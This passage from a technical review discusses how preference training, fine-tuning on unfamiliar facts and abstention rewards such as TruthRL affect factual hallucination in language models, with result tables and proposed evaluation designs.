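| DPO, both texts from the model's memory | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, text based on documents preferred | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Lin and colleagues think that the unfamiliar facts encouraged the model to write things it didn't know. The beam search method also pairs a truth from outside the model with the model's own falsehood. But their model also learned to make more claims per biography, about 48 instead of 36, which can't happen when the answer is a one-word birthplace.

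Gekhman and colleagues studied short answers and used ordinary fine-tuning without negatives. They collected 170 answers from PaLM 2-S to each question in EntityQuestions, some by taking the most probable tokens and some by random sampling, and varied the worked examples in the prompt. For 36% of the questions, none of the answers was correct, and they classed the corresponding facts as unknown. They then trained separate copies of the model on each class of facts and tested all of them on other facts.

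| Facts used for training | Accuracy, training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer sometimes correct | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never correct | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The model was slow to learn unknown facts, and most of the harm came after it had learned them, when it made more errors even on relations that weren't in the training data. Training on facts the model got right only in random samples also did some harm. This matters for the beam search method, which is designed for these cases, where the model can produce the truth but ranks a falsehood above it. The experiment used one model and many more passes over the training data than Liu and colleagues did, and Gekhman and colleagues left the effect of DPO to later research.

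Later studies have confirmed the damage in newer models and offer better explanations of it. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and its accuracy on other known facts fell from 93% to 78%. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall. Interference between similar names looks like the main reason models lose facts they had learned, because facts about random labels did far less harm than facts about realistic names. A habit of guessing alone should have made both equally harmful.

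The researchers reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 with self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy of it. Then they trained it on both known and new facts, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts. A developer could add this penalty to the beam search method, but probably only on facts the model already gets right, because on the Marrant question it would help preserve the wrong answer, Paris.

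In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 of them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. When all the birth-year questions concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on the birth years of people it had already learned about fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Its attention to the person's name also fell. Liu and colleagues attribute hallucinations to neglect of the subject, so training on unknown facts could worsen the problem their method is meant to fix.

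Continued pretraining of a base model, the stage Liu and colleagues chose, doesn't seem to offer protection either. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment at that stage, accuracy on birth years fell from 65.5% to 56.0% in a short run, and from 81.7% to 13.0% with ten times as much data. Ending a fine-tuning run with known facts helped a lot. When the last 20% of the examples were known facts and the rest were unknown, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

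Negatives might even make the model less likely to neglect the subject of the question. If Paris is the right answer for some painters and the wrong one for others, the model can distinguish the cases only by the painter's name. None of these three studies of short answers included negatives, so they establish a risk only in the preferred answers. The effect of adding popular falsehoods as negatives remains an inference.

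Training a model on true but unfamiliar text can raise or lower its accuracy. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that training Mistral-7B on Wikipedia text raised the share of correct claims in biographies of unseen people from 29.6% to 54.9%. Training it on its own claims, filtered by a classifier that reads the model's internal state, raised the share to 76.6%. But training Llama-2 on accurate plot summaries lowered its share of correct claims about other plots from 47.4% to 25.8%.

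The best reply to the worry about unknown facts is that few facts are unknown to large models, at least among those found in Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact was complete. They counted the fact as stored if a model usually completed it, or answered a question about it after reading the same passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't reliably recall 25 to 33% when asked without the passage and without time to reason. Rarity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those.

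Reordering answers should work well when a model has stored the relevant facts, but small models have stored fewer of them. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 hadn't stored was 85% with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion. Liu and colleagues trained models within that range, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and used questions that lean towards obscure facts. It would therefore make sense to test what a model knows before building preference pairs, and to treat the unknown facts separately.

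### Rewarding "I don't know"

One way to treat them is to teach the model to abstain. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The expected score from guessing is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is more than 0.5, so a model that can judge its own chances should otherwise abstain. If abstaining also scored −1, guessing would never be worse than abstaining.

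Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, reduced false answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% when the prompt included retrieved documents. The truthfulness score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, rose from 5.3 to 37.2. Ordinary DPO, which used fixed pairs, left false answers on CRAG almost unchanged at 43.7%.

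The results without documents are more relevant here because the model then has to rely on memory. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no documents | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary training on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining costs −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
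| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Ordinary training on true answers eliminated abstention, which is direct evidence that such training can teach a model to guess. However, the loss of correct answers may partly come from training on answers without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues object that abstention hides the gap in a model's knowledge. They also warn that models can come to say "I don't know" too often. Results from R-Tuning, which trains a model to say so on questions where it failed in all of 256 attempts, support this warning, as the model lost over a third of its correct answers. With TruthRL, the drop was only about one point, but the method didn't supply missing facts, and the version that penalised abstention found more correct answers. The reward can also lead a model to withhold a correct answer. In the Marrant case where Ghent ranks first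 with a probability of 0.46, the expected reward for saying "Ghent" is −0.08, so the model should abstain although its best guess is right.

When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to training questions the model didn't know with "I don't know", the model also gave fewer correct answers but far fewer false ones. With training stopped early, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% of all test questions, and false ones from 57% to 22%. The replacement also stopped longer training from lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

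The two approaches can work together. If the model sometimes gets a fact right, the preference pair would be "Ghent" over "Paris", and if it never does, the pair would be "I don't know" over "Paris". Beam search can supply the negative example in both cases.

### Testing with different tools

Liu and colleagues use beam search both to find negatives and to measure every result except accuracy. If beam search drops an answer early, that answer can't become a negative and won't appear in the list used for testing. The measures also don't show which falsehoods remain. If training replaced Steven Spielberg with Karl Jonsen just above Maria Lind, the hit ratio and the rank would stay the same.

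The overlap is only partial, because the test list is specific to each question and much longer than five draws from a pool, so it can include a likely falsehood that the pool missed. The full method was also more accurate. A more serious limitation is that the test keeps the wording and direction of the training questions and doesn't measure the model's answers when software samples them at random.

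Calderon and colleagues offer a good template for an independent test. For each of 2,150 facts, they asked two questions in the original direction and two in reverse. In one pair, the questions were where the band Oasis played its first concert and which band first played at the Boardwalk club. They sampled eight answers to each question at random, and another model graded them. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it was right more than half the time on all four questions. Graders from two companies agreed on 98.2% of the answers they compared.

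Reversing the question made recall harder, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Rewording the question had no significant effect, but it might affect a model that has just been trained on one template 15 times per fact. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions, on which reversal did little or no harm, so a model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce. To keep such questions independent of the training, the wrong options should come from people or another model rather than from the beam search list.

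With a copy trained on the likelihood term alone for comparison, the same procedure could check for each of the risks:

| Questions | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Unseen questions the model gets wrong | Errors move to names outside the pool |
| Unseen known facts with a true answer in the pool | The model forgets more than the comparison copy |
| Unseen facts the model doesn't know | More false answers and fewer abstentions |
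| Trained facts, reworded or reversed | Accuracy far below that for the original wording |

The full set of questions costs about $500 to run on a leading commercial model, so the expense is no great obstacle.

### Mixing the sources of negatives

A developer could also reduce some of these risks by drawing the five negatives from several sources. For the film question, three might come from the question's own beam search list, one from the shared pool and one from another model asked for a plausible director. The beam search list would include Jonsen, and the other model might supply names that beam search missed.

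Taking only one negative from the pool would also make training push less against popular answers that are true. In the birthplace example, Paris would still be the preferred answer in 50 pairs, but it would be the negative from the pool in about 50 instead of 248. The balance point would fall from 4.8% to 1%. Paris would also be a negative wherever it ranks high on a question's own list, but those are questions where the model is likely to give it wrongly. Mixing sources doesn't help with facts the model never learned, and more sources mean more candidates to check for false negatives.

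There is little evidence for mixing negatives from different sources. Liu and colleagues compared answers the model favours with answers that are popular by an outside measure, but didn't combine them. Chaduvula and colleagues trained on a mixture of existing and deliberately inserted falsehoods, but didn't compare this with training on either kind alone. A fair comparison would keep five pairs per question and the same likelihood term, change only where the negatives come from, and report accuracy on unseen questions separately for each relation.
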